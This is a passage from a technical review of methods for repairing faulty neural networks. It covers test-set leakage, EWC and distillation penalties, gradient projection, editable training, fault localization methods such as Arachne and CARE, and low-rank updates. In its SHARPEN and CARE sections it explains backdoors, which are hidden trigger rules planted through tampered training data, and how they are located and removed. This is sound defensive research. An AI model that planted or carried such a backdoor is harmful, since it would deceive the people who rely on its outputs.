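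Li and colleagues report that HybridRepair outperforms both earlier repair methods and standard semi-supervised ones, especially when the field data differs from the training data. In You and colleagues' comparison, FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD worked on all five datasets, but HybridRepair did not. These four methods date from 2020 to 2022, but You and colleagues still used them to represent data-based repair in 2025. Their benchmarks contained only image classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how well data-based repair would work on language models.

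### When the training data caused the failure

All of these methods require sound original training data. If some photographs of fox squirrels were labeled "sea lion", replay would reinforce the mistake that the repair set is meant to correct. Removing the bad examples doesn't correct the network by itself, because the trained weights already reflect them.

*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) finds the training examples responsible for a set of failures and erases their influence from the network. It aims to correct those failures and similar ones while keeping accuracy at a given level on a separate set of benchmark cases. If a faulty label caused many similar errors, a few of them may be enough to find the label.

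The search for the training examples responsible for a failure can pick the wrong ones, and erasing good examples makes the network worse. Even a bad example can contain useful information. A mislabelled photograph of a squirrel still shows what a squirrel looks like. In *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use a set of examples known to be clean to identify harmful training data. They then separate the useful information in that data from the harmful information, and use the useful part to improve the network.

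Huang and colleagues found that their method helped most when harmful examples were hard to identify and the search flagged a lot of good data by mistake. In such cases it still improved performance, while the methods they compared it with made the network worse. But their method depends on having a clean set. If the same people labelled the clean set and the training data under the same mistaken instructions, the clean set would contain the same errors and couldn't expose them.

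### Repair data in the test set

The official test set is a convenient source of failures, but using it for both repair and evaluation can make a repair look much better than it is. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and a repair fixes 500 of the errors by memorizing them, with no other effect. Test accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, but accuracy on new images stays at 90%.

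Dropping the 500 images used for repair from the test set still inflates accuracy, because the other 9,500 include all 9,000 that the network already got right. Even the unrepaired network scores 94.7% on them. A fair comparison requires setting aside images for repair at random, before anyone looks for errors, or at least scoring both networks on the same remaining images.

FSGMix and DeepRepair are among the methods whose original evaluations used test data improperly, according to You and colleagues. Both methods used 1,000 failures from altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test set for the repair and measured success on the other failures. That alone need not cause leakage, the passing of information from the test data into the repair, because the two groups contain different image files. But for FSGMix, Ren and colleagues saved the version of the network with the highest test accuracy, which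 favours versions that happened to do well on those images. For DeepRepair, Yu and colleagues made five copies of each test photograph at different severities of corruption, so copies of one photograph could land in both groups. This matters less for DeepRepair, which takes only the style of a failing image, than for the rival methods in the same experiment that trained on the failing images directly.

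HUDD's evaluation has a less direct form of leakage. Fahmy and colleagues used errors on the test set to choose new training images and then reported accuracy on the same test set. The network never trained on a test image, but the new images were the ones most like its test errors. The two methods they compared with HUDD chose images without this information. Leakage might therefore explain part of HUDD's lead of 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points over the better of the two. It explains little of HUDD's total improvement, which reached 30 points on one network, because the other methods improved that network nearly as much.

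In their own comparison, You and colleagues kept separate sets for training, repair, validation and testing. For CIFAR-10, they used 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for each of the others. They repaired networks using the repair set, chose the best version using the validation set and used the test set only for the final score.

The separation was weaker for ImageNet. Those experiments started from a network that others had already trained, and drew the validation images from ImageNet's training set. The network had probably been trained on those images, so choosing a version by its validation score may have favoured repairs that preserved memorized answers. The final test images were still separate, so this overlap could have led to a poor choice of version but would not have inflated its test score.

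## Penalties and constraints that hold old behaviour in place

Replay needs the old data, and every replayed example adds to the training time. Another way to protect old answers is to change the training procedure so that harmful weight changes become costly or impossible. Most methods of this kind minimize

loss on the repair set + λ × penalty

where the penalty grows as the network departs from the original one, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Some methods use a hard bound instead, so training can move the weights freely up to a limit but no further. The methods differ mainly in what they measure. Users care about changes in the network's answers, but changes in its weights are much easier to track.

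### Staying close to the old weights

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, changed facts stored in BERT-Base, a language model that fills in missing words. One such edit might move the Della Pia Glacier from Antarctica to Asia. Ideally, they would have minimized the loss on the changed facts while letting the average loss on all other facts rise by at most a small amount. But checking that condition during training means running the network on all the other facts again and again. They therefore replaced it with a bound on the weights:

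minimize the loss on the changed facts, subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

Here θ₀ is the list of old weights and ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance from them. The loss is a continuous function of the weights, so a small enough move can't change the loss much. Zhu and colleagues tried both the straight-line distance and the largest change in any single weight, and got more stable results with the second, which is also easy to enforce. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) describes moving any weight that has gone too far back to the edge of its allowed range after each gradient step.

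The bound prevented most of the forgetting. Before the edits, the model answered 50.5% of about 34,000 questions correctly, one question per fact. Zhu and colleagues then changed 32 facts by training only the last layer. Without a bound, the model learned 82.5% of the changed facts but got only 1.1% of the others right. With a bound, it learned 77.8% and got 43.4% of the others right. The fall from 50.5% to 43.4% is still a net loss of about 2,400 correct answers, while the model learned only 25 new ones. Zhu and colleagues chose the bound that gave the highest average of the two accuracies, which gives the 32 changed facts as much weight as all the others combined. With a tighter bound, the model would have kept more old answers and learned fewer new ones.

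The more facts a repair changes, the harder it is to preserve the rest. When Zhu and colleagues changed 512 facts, accuracy on the others fell to 21% or less in each of the three layers they compared. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) uses a soft penalty instead of a hard bound, and finds that the best strength depends heavily on the number of edits, because more edits need larger weight changes. With the penalty tuned for 10,000 edits, fine-tuning reached near-perfect efficacy but still disturbed many unrelated facts.

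Neither version needs old data during training, but choosing the limit or the penalty strength requires some old inputs with known answers, since the distance alone doesn't show how much damage a repair has done.

### Why a small change in weights can be a large change in outputs

Many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in an output. Suppose each of the 727,626 entries in SqueezeNet's parameter gradient were 0.01 in size, and every weight moved by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output. To first order, the output would rise by about 7.3, which is enough to change almost any answer.

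A large change in weights can also have no effect. If we multiply all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU unit by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10, every output of the network stays the same. Fu and Li add that restricting a repair to a few weights or a single layer doesn't solve the problem, because it limits which weights change but not how the outputs change.

In the small classifier from earlier sections, with its bias included, fixing the buggy input b means moving the weights by at least 0.33 in straight-line distance. Fixing b without breaking the old input q takes at least 0.75. A bound on this distance therefore makes the repair impossible if it is below 0.33, and if it is between 0.33 and 0.75, every repair it allows breaks q. A looser bound permits repairs that don't break q, but gradient steps on b alone still take the shortest route, which does.

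### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) measures distance differently. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed minimizing

loss on the new data + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value. The importance Fᵢ is the stiffness of the spring, so weights that mattered little to the old task can move freely. To calculate Fᵢ, we take an old input x and a possible answer y, and find how fast the log-probability of y changes as weight i changes. We square this rate, average over the possible answers using the network's own probabilities, and then average over the old inputs:

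Fᵢ = average over x of Σ_y p(y|x) · (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²

These numbers are the diagonal of a larger table called the Fisher information matrix. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) explains why the full matrix is a natural choice. For small weight changes, a penalty based on it approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, so it roughly measures how much the outputs change. The penalty also doesn't depend on how a program stores the weights. If we store ten times a weight, the squared change becomes a hundred times larger, but the weight's importance becomes a hundred times smaller.

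The full matrix for SqueezeNet would have about 529 billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. This discards information about how changes in different weights combine. Suppose we lower b's score in the small classifier from 0.5 to −0.01 and calculate the Fisher matrix from p, q and r, treating each score as log-odds. The repair with the smallest plain distance lowers q's score by 0.476, which is more than its margin of 0.4. The repair with the smallest diagonal EWC penalty lowers it by 0.467, which is still too much. The repair with the smallest full-matrix penalty lowers it by 0.390, so q is still classified correctly.

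Even so, the diagonal version works well in many experiments. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed random order. Plain training on the shuffled digits made the network forget the originals, and an equal penalty on every weight prevented it from learning the shuffled ones properly. With EWC, it learned both. In *Fishers for Free?* (2025), penalties weighted by importance also did significantly better than an equal penalty. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, which reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly slower learning on new tasks.

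The measure that predicted forgetting in *MixSD* also used a diagonal Fisher, to compare the average curvature along a weight update with that in a random direction. However, the 979 examples used to estimate the Fisher came from the same five benchmarks that measured the forgetting, and an importance estimate can protect only behaviour that its data covers.

The Fisher estimate is also valid only near the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to play the video game Breakout and then added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less harm than noise spread equally over all the weights. But changes that should have had no effect according to the estimate did just as much harm as the noise that mostly avoided important weights.

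### Getting the importance right

Many programs calculate Fᵢ using only the recorded correct answer instead of averaging over all possible answers. This shortcut is called the empirical Fisher, and it behaves badly on the inputs that matter most in a repair. In a classifier with two categories, an old input's contribution to Fᵢ is the squared gradient of its score, multiplied by a factor that depends on the probability the network gives the correct answer:

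| Probability of the correct answer | Exact Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Reversed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (confidently right) | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 (barely right) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 (confidently wrong) | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

With the empirical Fisher, a confident mistake counts almost ten thousand times as much as a confident correct answer. If the data used for the estimate includes inputs like those the model gets wrong, EWC will therefore hold in place the weights that the repair has to change. Leaving known failures out of that data avoids most of this problem.

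The low factor for confident correct answers can also make the whole penalty too weak. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that importance values computed after training had converged were so small that the penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. The paper's solution is to compute them earlier, at the tenth pass through the data. A larger λ would also restore the penalty's size, but it wouldn't correct the relative importance of confident and uncertain inputs.

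Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, instead reverse the sign of the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, only when computing importance. As the last column of the table shows, this gives confident correct answers high importance and confident mistakes almost none. They report that this method clearly beats ordinary EWC and several variants. One of these variants, Memory Aware Synapses, measures how sensitive the size of the output is to each weight. It can unnecessarily protect weights that affect very negative logits, even though those logits barely affect the answer. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) traces EWC's difficulty more generally to the size of the loss gradient at the output and proposes a correction for any differentiable loss.

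Low importance for a confident answer is partly justified, because a small weight change is less likely to overturn such an answer than one with a thin margin. It becomes a problem when the repair moves the weights far enough to put confident answers at risk too.

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested how much the choice of estimate matters. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 as a sequence of five tasks with two categories each. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 84.9% with the exact one. The 1.6-point difference between the two estimates is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs were independent, so it is much less certain than the benefit of EWC itself. Computing the exact Fisher on just 500 old examples gave 84.6% and added 41 seconds to a run of 627 seconds, compared with 345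 seconds for the full training set. After that, EWC needs no old data, only the old value and the importance of each weight.

The network in this experiment had a separate output layer for each task, which makes forgetting easier to avoid than in a repair, where old and corrected answers share the same outputs. Sinitsin and colleagues came closer to repair when they added EWC to their gradient editor and changed the labels of single CIFAR-10 images. EWC reduced the average absolute change in test error per edit from 5.3 to 1.9 points with plain gradient descent, and from 1.8 to 1.2 points with RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With RMSProp, however, about 2% of the edits no longer succeeded within ten steps.

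### Matching the old outputs

Distillation measures changes in outputs directly. Before the repair, we run the original network on a set of reference inputs and store its predicted probabilities. During fine-tuning, the penalty is the average over those inputs of

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ_y p_old(y) · ln( p_old(y) / p_new(y) )

which is zero when the two networks predict the same probabilities. The reference inputs don't need labels, so distillation can use ordinary images from a deployed system when the original training set is unavailable. Unlike EWC, it keeps checking the outputs as the weights move, so it doesn't rely on an estimate made at the starting point. The price is that each step has to run the network on reference inputs as well as repair inputs, and behaviour that the reference inputs don't exercise gets no protection.

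A small divergence doesn't always mean few answers changed. Suppose a classifier with two categories gave the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and now gives it 0.45. The answer is now wrong, but the divergence is only 0.045. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the answer stays right, but the divergence is 0.18, four times as large. A penalty on divergence may therefore discourage the harmless change more strongly than the harmful one.

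Distillation also preserves old mistakes. If the reference inputs include failures that resemble the repair set, the penalty opposes the repair on the inputs to which it should generalize. Focal distillation, which Yan and colleagues proposed for replacing an old classifier with a new one, gives more weight to inputs that the old classifier got right. This directs the penalty towards negative flips, but requires labels for the reference inputs. Focal distillation doesn't remove the mismatch between 0.045 and 0.18, since the original network got both inputs right.

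Training a network to match old outputs can even correct some mistakes. Sinitsin and colleagues added a layer to DenseNet-169, an ImageNet classifier, and fine-tuned it to reproduce the original network's predictions. Its error on the ImageNet validation images fell from 25.5% to 24.3%. They attribute this to self-distillation, in which a network trained to copy another's outputs sometimes outperforms the original.

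A related approach for language models changes the answers in the repair set instead of adding reference inputs. Human-written answers often contain words to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on them causes large weight updates. On-policy self-distillation has the model generate its own answers and trains it to match the probabilities from a copy of itself that has the correct fact in its prompt. *MixSD* builds a new training answer from two versions of the same model, one that is given the fact and one that isn't, choosing at random which version supplies each token. The table shows results for two Qwen3 models learning invented facts. It measures retained ability by the average score on five general benchmarks.

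| Training | 1.7B model: new facts | 1.7B model: benchmarks | 4B model: new facts | 4B model: benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56.5% | 0% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99% | 14.3% | 100% | 43.2% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99% | 5.1% | 100% | 60.6% |
| MixSD, 30% of tokens without the fact | 100% | 39.9% | 94% | 74.3% |

On the smaller model, on-policy self-distillation did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning, so using the model's own outputs isn't enough to prevent forgetting. MixSD did better on both models, though the smaller one still lost more than a quarter of its benchmark score. In ordinary fine-tuning, 27% to 42% of the target tokens had a probability below about 1 in 3,000 under the original model, compared with 4% to 8% in MixSD.

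### Removing the part of a step that harms old data

Gradient projection changes the direction of each step instead of adding a penalty. Let g be the gradient of the repair loss and h the gradient of the loss on a sample of old data. When g · h is negative, so that the two goals conflict, projection replaces g with

g′ = g − (g · h / h · h) · h

If the repair loss has gradient g = (3, 1) and the old loss has gradient h = (−1, 2), then g · h = −3 + 2 = −1 and h · h = 5, so the projected gradient is g′ = (3, 1) + 0.2 · (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). Since g′ · h = −2.8 + 2.8 = 0, a small step no longer raises the old loss to first order. With learning rate η, the projected step lowers the repair loss by about 9.8η, compared with about 10η for the original step. When g · h is zero or positive, the step needs no correction.

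Gradient Episodic Memory, a 2017 method that stores old examples to constrain new training, needs those examples during the repair, with labels that agree with the repair. Zhu and colleagues point out that when a repair changes a fact, the stored examples may still contain the old version. The memory might then need updating first.

A more basic weakness is that h is close to zero in a well-trained network, so its direction is little help in identifying harmful steps. Because h is an average, a step can also leave the average loss unchanged while raising the loss on some inputs and lowering it on others. Projecting against the gradients of individual outputs avoids both problems, since those gradients don't vanish when the loss does. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* instead uses the Fisher matrix to define which directions count as orthogonal.

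In the small classifier, projecting each step against the output gradients of p and q gives a repair that gradient steps on b alone can't reach. The table compares this repair with the earlier ones. All of them lower b's score to −0.01, and the other scores need to stay positive.

| Repair of b | Distance moved | Score of p | Score of q | Score of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
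| Steps on b alone | 0.34 | 0.61 | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| Smallest diagonal EWC penalty | 0.37 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.94 |
| Smallest penalty with the full Fisher matrix | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 1.18 |
| Projection against p and q | 4.84 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.65 |

The repair that moves the weights farthest is the only one that leaves the scores of p and q unchanged. Nothing protected r, but its score happened to move in the safe direction. The weights have to move so far because b and q are similar. Removing everything that would change p or q leaves little of the original step, so fixing b takes a large multiple of what remains. The large move does no harm to p and q in a linear classifier, but in a deep network it would take the weights well outside the range where the gradients are accurate.

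Without the bias, projection against q alone fixes b only after the weights have moved from (1, 0) past (−8, 4). At that point, p and r have scores of −7.2 and −10, so the network keeps its old answer on q but loses its old answers on p and r. Protecting more inputs prevents such losses but takes more memory. For SqueezeNet, storing one output gradient for each of just 1,000 inputs requires about 728 million numbers.

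### Mixing old and repaired weights

Interpolation limits the damage after fine-tuning has finished. It combines the two sets of weights as

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_repaired

where α = 0 gives the original network and α = 1 the repaired one. The usual way to choose α is to try several values and measure the repair rate and negative flip rate for each on held-out inputs. A developer can then take the value with the highest repair rate among those with an acceptable number of negative flips. This requires no further training, but the inputs used to choose α can't also serve as the final test.

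Near a minimum of the old loss, damage grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so a network at α = 0.5 keeps about half of the intended change with only about a quarter of the damage. Going part of the way helps most when fine-tuning has gone further than necessary. In the bias-free example, training until b's score reached −2 broke both p and q. Moving only 24% of the way to those weights brings b to −0.1 and makes p right again, but q stays wrong. Stopping the training early would give the same result, because every step on b points in the same direction.

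Interpolation can help only if some point on the line between the two networks fixes the buggy inputs without breaking others. Networks along the line can also be worse than those at either end. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, and the correct output is 2. The weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give 2, but the weights halfway between them, (1.5, 1.5), give 2.25.

### Training a network to be easy to correct

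Editable training starts before anyone has found an error. Sinitsin and colleagues train the network so that a few gradient steps on a future mistake will correct it without changing much else. For each batch of training data, they simulate an edit:

1. Take a training image and choose a random label for it.
2. Run the editor, which takes up to ten gradient steps to make the network give that label. This produces a temporary set of edited weights θ′.
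3. Measure how well the unedited network does its normal task, whether the edit succeeded, and how much it changed the predictions for other inputs.
4. Update the original weights θ to improve all three, and discard θ′.

The quantity they minimize is

L_base(θ) + c_edit · max(0, l(θ′)) + c_loc · KL(outputs of θ ‖ outputs of θ′)

L_base is the ordinary training loss, and l(θ′) is zero or less once the edited network ranks the chosen label first. The last term is the same kind of penalty as in distillation, but it measures the side effects of an edit that hasn't happened yet. The fourth step works because the whole editing procedure is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute how changing the starting weights would change the edited weights. Training also adjusts the editor's learning rate.

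Sinitsin and colleagues found that an edit to an ordinary network did the most damage to its predictions for images in the same class as the edited image's original label. This pattern seemed weaker after editable training. They suggest that editable training works because most networks have more capacity than their task requires, so the weights can be arranged to make corrections interfere less with each other.

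Most of the computing time is spent before deployment. When the editor could change only one part of the network, editable training on CIFAR-10 took about 2.5 times as long as normal training. For ImageNet, Sinitsin et al. fine-tuned already trained networks for editability, which took less than 48 hours on a single consumer graphics card. An edit then took less than 150 milliseconds. You et al. still classify editable training as a retraining method, and a buyer who has the network but not the data can't use it.

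Setting c_loc too high reduces ordinary accuracy, and the procedure does not guarantee that a particular future edit will succeed. The simulated edits should also resemble the real ones. A network is more likely to mistake a bird for a plane than for a truck, so using random labels trains it on many corrections that nobody will need. Choosing labels that the network already ranked fairly high caused less damage on difficult photographs than choosing at random. Training on 6,500 real photographs of that kind brought no further improvement.

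## Fine-tuning only part of the weights

Penalties and projections let a repair move any weight, within limits. Another approach freezes most of the weights and changes only a few. It starts with fault localization, a term from software debugging that here means ranking the weights or units by how much they contribute to the failures. The repair then changes the highest-ranked ones, using gradient steps or a search.

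Freezing weights changes the side effects of a gradient step. If S is the set of weights that can move, a small step on a buggy input b carries over to another input x in the ratio

change in f(x) / change in f(b) ≈ Σ_{i∈S} ∂ᵢf(x) · ∂ᵢf(b) / Σ_{i∈S} (∂ᵢf(b))²

where ∂ᵢf is the rate at which the output changes with weight i. Full fine-tuning has the same ratio with every weight in the sums. A good choice of S includes weights that matter at b and little elsewhere. A bad choice can make the ratio larger than it was for full fine-tuning.

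### Comparing gradients on buggy and correct inputs

Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022), in *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data*, address the case where the owner of a network has a list of misclassified inputs but no training set. Their method, I-REPAIR, works as follows, according to You and colleagues:

1. Use gradients to estimate how strongly each weight influences the buggy inputs, and how strongly it influences inputs that the network gets right.
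2. Select the weights that matter more to the buggy inputs than to the correct ones.
3. Update only those weights by backpropagation.

The correct inputs replace replay, but they help choose which weights to fine-tune, and the method doesn't need many of them. Henriksen and colleagues report accuracy drops up to 90% smaller than those of rival methods. In the best case, a drop of 5 points would shrink to half a point.

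The small classifier from earlier sections shows the uses and limits of such a comparison. It starts with weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 and a bias of zero. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the buggy input b is 0.31 for w₁, 0.62 for w₂ and 0.62 for the bias. The average gradients over the correct inputs p, q and r are −0.23, −0.09 and −0.31, in the same order. One simple way to compare them is to divide the size of the gradient at b by the size of the average, which gives 1.3 for w₁, 6.7 for w₂ and 2.0 for the bias. The table shows the classifier's scores for the correct inputs, which need to stay positive, after different repairs have lowered its score for b to −0.01.

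| What changes | How | Score of p | Score of q | Score of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Steps on b | 0.61 | −0.08 | 0.77 |
| w₁ only | Steps on b | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| w₂ only | Steps on b | 0.90 | −0.06 | 1.26 |
| w₂ and bias | Steps on b | 0.69 | −0.08 | 0.87 |
| w₂ and bias | Set to −2 and 1.49 | 2.09 | 0.09 | 3.49 |

The choice of weight matters. Changing w₁, which has the lowest score, breaks all three correct answers. Changing w₂ breaks only q, hardly affects p, and makes r safer. The risk to q is hard to see in the average gradient because the gradients of q and r with respect to w₂ have opposite signs and partly cancel.

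Changing a single parameter can't fix b without breaking something. Changing w₂ and the bias together can, but the bias has to rise while w₂ falls, and every gradient step on b lowers both. So even after localization finds a workable set of weights, finding the right values for them still requires information about the old inputs.

In a well-trained network, confident correct answers also have gradients close to zero, even for the weights they depend on, so the comparison is little help in identifying which weights are safe to change.

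### Arachne: searching for new values

A search over weights can test old inputs directly. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced a method called Arachne. The original version changed only weights leading into the output layer and ranked them using only inputs the network got wrong. The revised paper, *Arachne*, extends the method to every layer and also uses inputs the network got right in the ranking.

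Each weight gets two scores. One is based on the loss L:

gradient score = |∂L/∂w| on buggy inputs / (1 + |∂L/∂w| on correct inputs)

The other is based on forward impact, which for a weight wᵢⱼ from unit i to unit j is

(oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) · ∂O/∂oⱼ

Here oᵢ is the average output of unit i and O is the network's final output. The fraction is the share of unit j's input that comes through this weight, and ∂O/∂oⱼ is the effect of unit j on the final output. As before, Arachne divides the value on buggy inputs by one plus the value on correct inputs. It keeps the weights that no other weight beats on both scores (the Pareto front), usually fewer than 30.

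Sohn and colleagues add one to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this can nearly erase the difference between buggy and correct inputs that the score is meant to measure. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.02 on the buggy inputs. Its score is 0.0200 if its gradient on the correct inputs is zero, and 0.0196 if that gradient is also 0.02. The added one also makes the ranking depend on how the weights are scaled. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights, as described earlier, leaves the network's answers unchanged but changes the gradients, and therefore Arachne's score. Without the added one, the ratio would stay the same.

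Arachne then uses differential evolution to choose the new values. It keeps 100 candidate lists of weights. To propose a new candidate, it takes one list, adds a multiple of the difference between two others, and usually carries over some values from the candidate it might replace. The new candidate replaces the old one if its fitness is at least as high. An input adds 1 to the fitness if the network gets it right and 1/(1 + loss) if not. Unlike cross-entropy, this fitness function doesn't reward making a right answer more confident.

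The fitness multiplies the contribution of each buggy input by α, which is 10 by default. Suppose the correct answer to a buggy input starts with a probability of 1%. Fixing it adds 8.2 to the fitness, while breaking a previously correct answer so that its loss becomes 0.7 subtracts only 0.41. The search would therefore accept up to 19 such mistakes for one fix. For two tasks with only two or three categories, Sohn and colleagues found experimentally that lower α values of 2 and 1 worked better. They suspect that a large α is more likely to cause overfitting when there are so few categories.

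In the researchers' tests, the patches corrected an average of 61.3% of unseen errors of the targeted kinds, such as cats labelled as dogs. Apricot corrected an average of 10.2%, but the researchers had adapted it to target specific errors and cut its extra training from 20 passes through the data to five.

### NeuRecover and SHARPEN: comparing two networks

*NeuRecover* (2022) looks for faults by comparing the final network with a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. An input has regressed if the checkpoint got it right and the final network gets it wrong, and improved if the reverse is true. NeuRecover selects weights that changed a lot after the checkpoint and affect the outputs for regressed inputs but not improved ones. It then searches for new values by particle swarm optimization, as in the simplified version that Nakagawa and colleagues used.

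This comparison doesn't help with an input that every checkpoint got wrong. It also requires saved checkpoints, which the buyer of a finished network may not have. It may be more useful for undoing damage from an earlier fine-tuning, because the network from before that fine-tuning can serve as the checkpoint and every negative flip is a regressed input.

SHARPEN, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, uses Shapley values to measure how much each unit contributes to an output of the network. In game theory, these values divide a team's payoff among its players. Each player's share is the average amount that the player adds over every order in which the team could have assembled. SHARPEN treats the units as players and the output as the payoff. There are far too many possible orders to work through, so it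 uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on reference inputs and needs only one backward pass.

Their main example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. Any image that contains a certain trigger, such as a small white square, gets the label the attacker chose. SHARPEN calculates the contribution S of every unit to that label, in both the faulty network and a clean one, on the same triggered image. The scores of unit j and of a layer with M units are

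unit score = |S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|

layer score = (1/M) · Σⱼ |S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|

It first picks the layers with the highest scores and then the highest-scoring units within them. It then repairs these units with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). CMA-ES draws candidate changes from a bell-shaped distribution, moves the distribution towards the better candidates, and learns which parameters should change together. The repair of the small classifier depends on such a joint change, because w₂ has to fall as the bias rises. But the covariance matrix for 1,000 parameters has about 500,000 distinct entries, so localization has to come first.

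The need for a clean network is a serious limitation, because someone who has one could often use it instead of the faulty one. The comparison also assumes that unit j has the same function in both networks, which is unlikely if they were trained separately from different random initial weights. For ordinary misclassifications, an earlier checkpoint might serve as the clean network, but Sun, Chen and colleagues tested SHARPEN on backdoors, deliberately altered images and unfairness.

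### CARE: holding units at fixed values

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, rank units by experiment. Their method, CARE, holds a unit's output at a fixed value β, runs the network on many sampled inputs and measures the average misbehaviour y:

causal attribution of unit v = E[ y | do(v = β) ]

The "do" means the program sets the value directly instead of using inputs that happen to produce it. For a backdoor, y is the network's output for the attacker's label. For fairness, y is the change in output when only a protected attribute, such as gender, changes.

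A gradient gives the effect of a very small intervention, so Sun and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that gradients capture only statistical correlation. CARE differs in practice because it can make large changes. When a ReLU unit is off for all the buggy inputs, the weights leading into it have zero gradients on those inputs, so ranking weights by those gradients would leave them out. Holding the unit at a positive value can show whether switching it on would help.

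CARE selects the top 10% of units and searches for new weights by particle swarm optimization, minimizing

(1 − α) · misbehaviour + α · (1 − accuracy)

In one example, a network predicted whether people earn more than $50,000, and it predicted this for women and men at rates that differed by 1.30 percentage points. CARE reduced the gap to 0.70 points by changing the weights of 13 of the network's 139 units, while accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. The repair took 240 seconds, and localization took half of that time. Localization takes longer in larger networks because every unit needs its own set of runs.

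All these methods choose the weights or units before the repair starts. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) describes a method that chooses again after each change. It uses gradients to find the unit most responsible for a counterexample, moves that unit's output in the direction that reduces the violation, and runs a verifier. If the network still breaks the rule, the method repeats these steps, perhaps with a different unit.

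### Choosing a whole layer

The simplest choice is to tune one layer and freeze the rest. The best layer to tune depends on what went wrong. Suppose a camera fault halves the value of every pixel. Doubling the first layer's weights on the pixels gives the rest of the network exactly the signals it used to receive. If only the last layer were tuned, it would have to compensate for changed signals in all the layers before it. But the doubled weights would make the signals from normal images too large, so a network that has to handle both kinds of image needs a compromise or a way to tell them apart.

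A fault in the labels calls for a change to the last layer. If the training data had "fox squirrel" and "sea lion" swapped throughout, exchanging the two categories' weights and biases in that layer would correct every affected answer. Tuning the last layer also takes relatively little computation, because the outputs of the earlier layers stay fixed and a program needs to calculate them only once for each input. But if two photographs that need different labels produce identical inputs to the last layer, no change to that layer can give them different labels.

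*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* found that changing only the output layer had limited success on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Training only the last layer doesn't prevent forgetting either. When Zhu and colleagues edited BERT this way without bounding the weights, it lost nearly all its other facts.

*NNrepair* (2021) changes weights in one layer, either the last or one in the middle, and uses a constraint solver to find their new values. In its worked example, a ReLU unit that should be off for a certain category is on for a misclassified example because its input is 0.875. Changing one incoming weight from −1.5 to −1.9 lowers this input to −0.225 and switches the unit off. The solver must also satisfy constraints from correctly classified examples. Sun and colleagues object that a fault may span several layers. Methods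 that guarantee a fix by linear programming also work on one layer, because the output then depends on the weights in a simpler way.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the change instead of its location. For a layer with an m × n weight matrix W, it freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is much smaller than m and n. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and r = 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Every entry of W′ can differ from W, but the entries can't all change independently, because the update's effect on the layer's output depends only on the r numbers that A computes from the input.

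Limiting the rank of the update restricts a small repair less than it seems to. A plain gradient step on one input h to the layer already makes a rank-one change to W, −η · δ · hᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. A step on 20 inputs has a rank of at most 20, though in a language model each token counts as an input. The step changes the layer's output for another input h′ in proportion to h · h′, so it can still cause errors on inputs that resemble the buggy one at this layer. A limit on the rank should matter more in long training on many inputs. Su and Zhang used low-rank updates in their experiments on forgetting, and their models still forgot some facts.

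### Do failures sit in a few weights?

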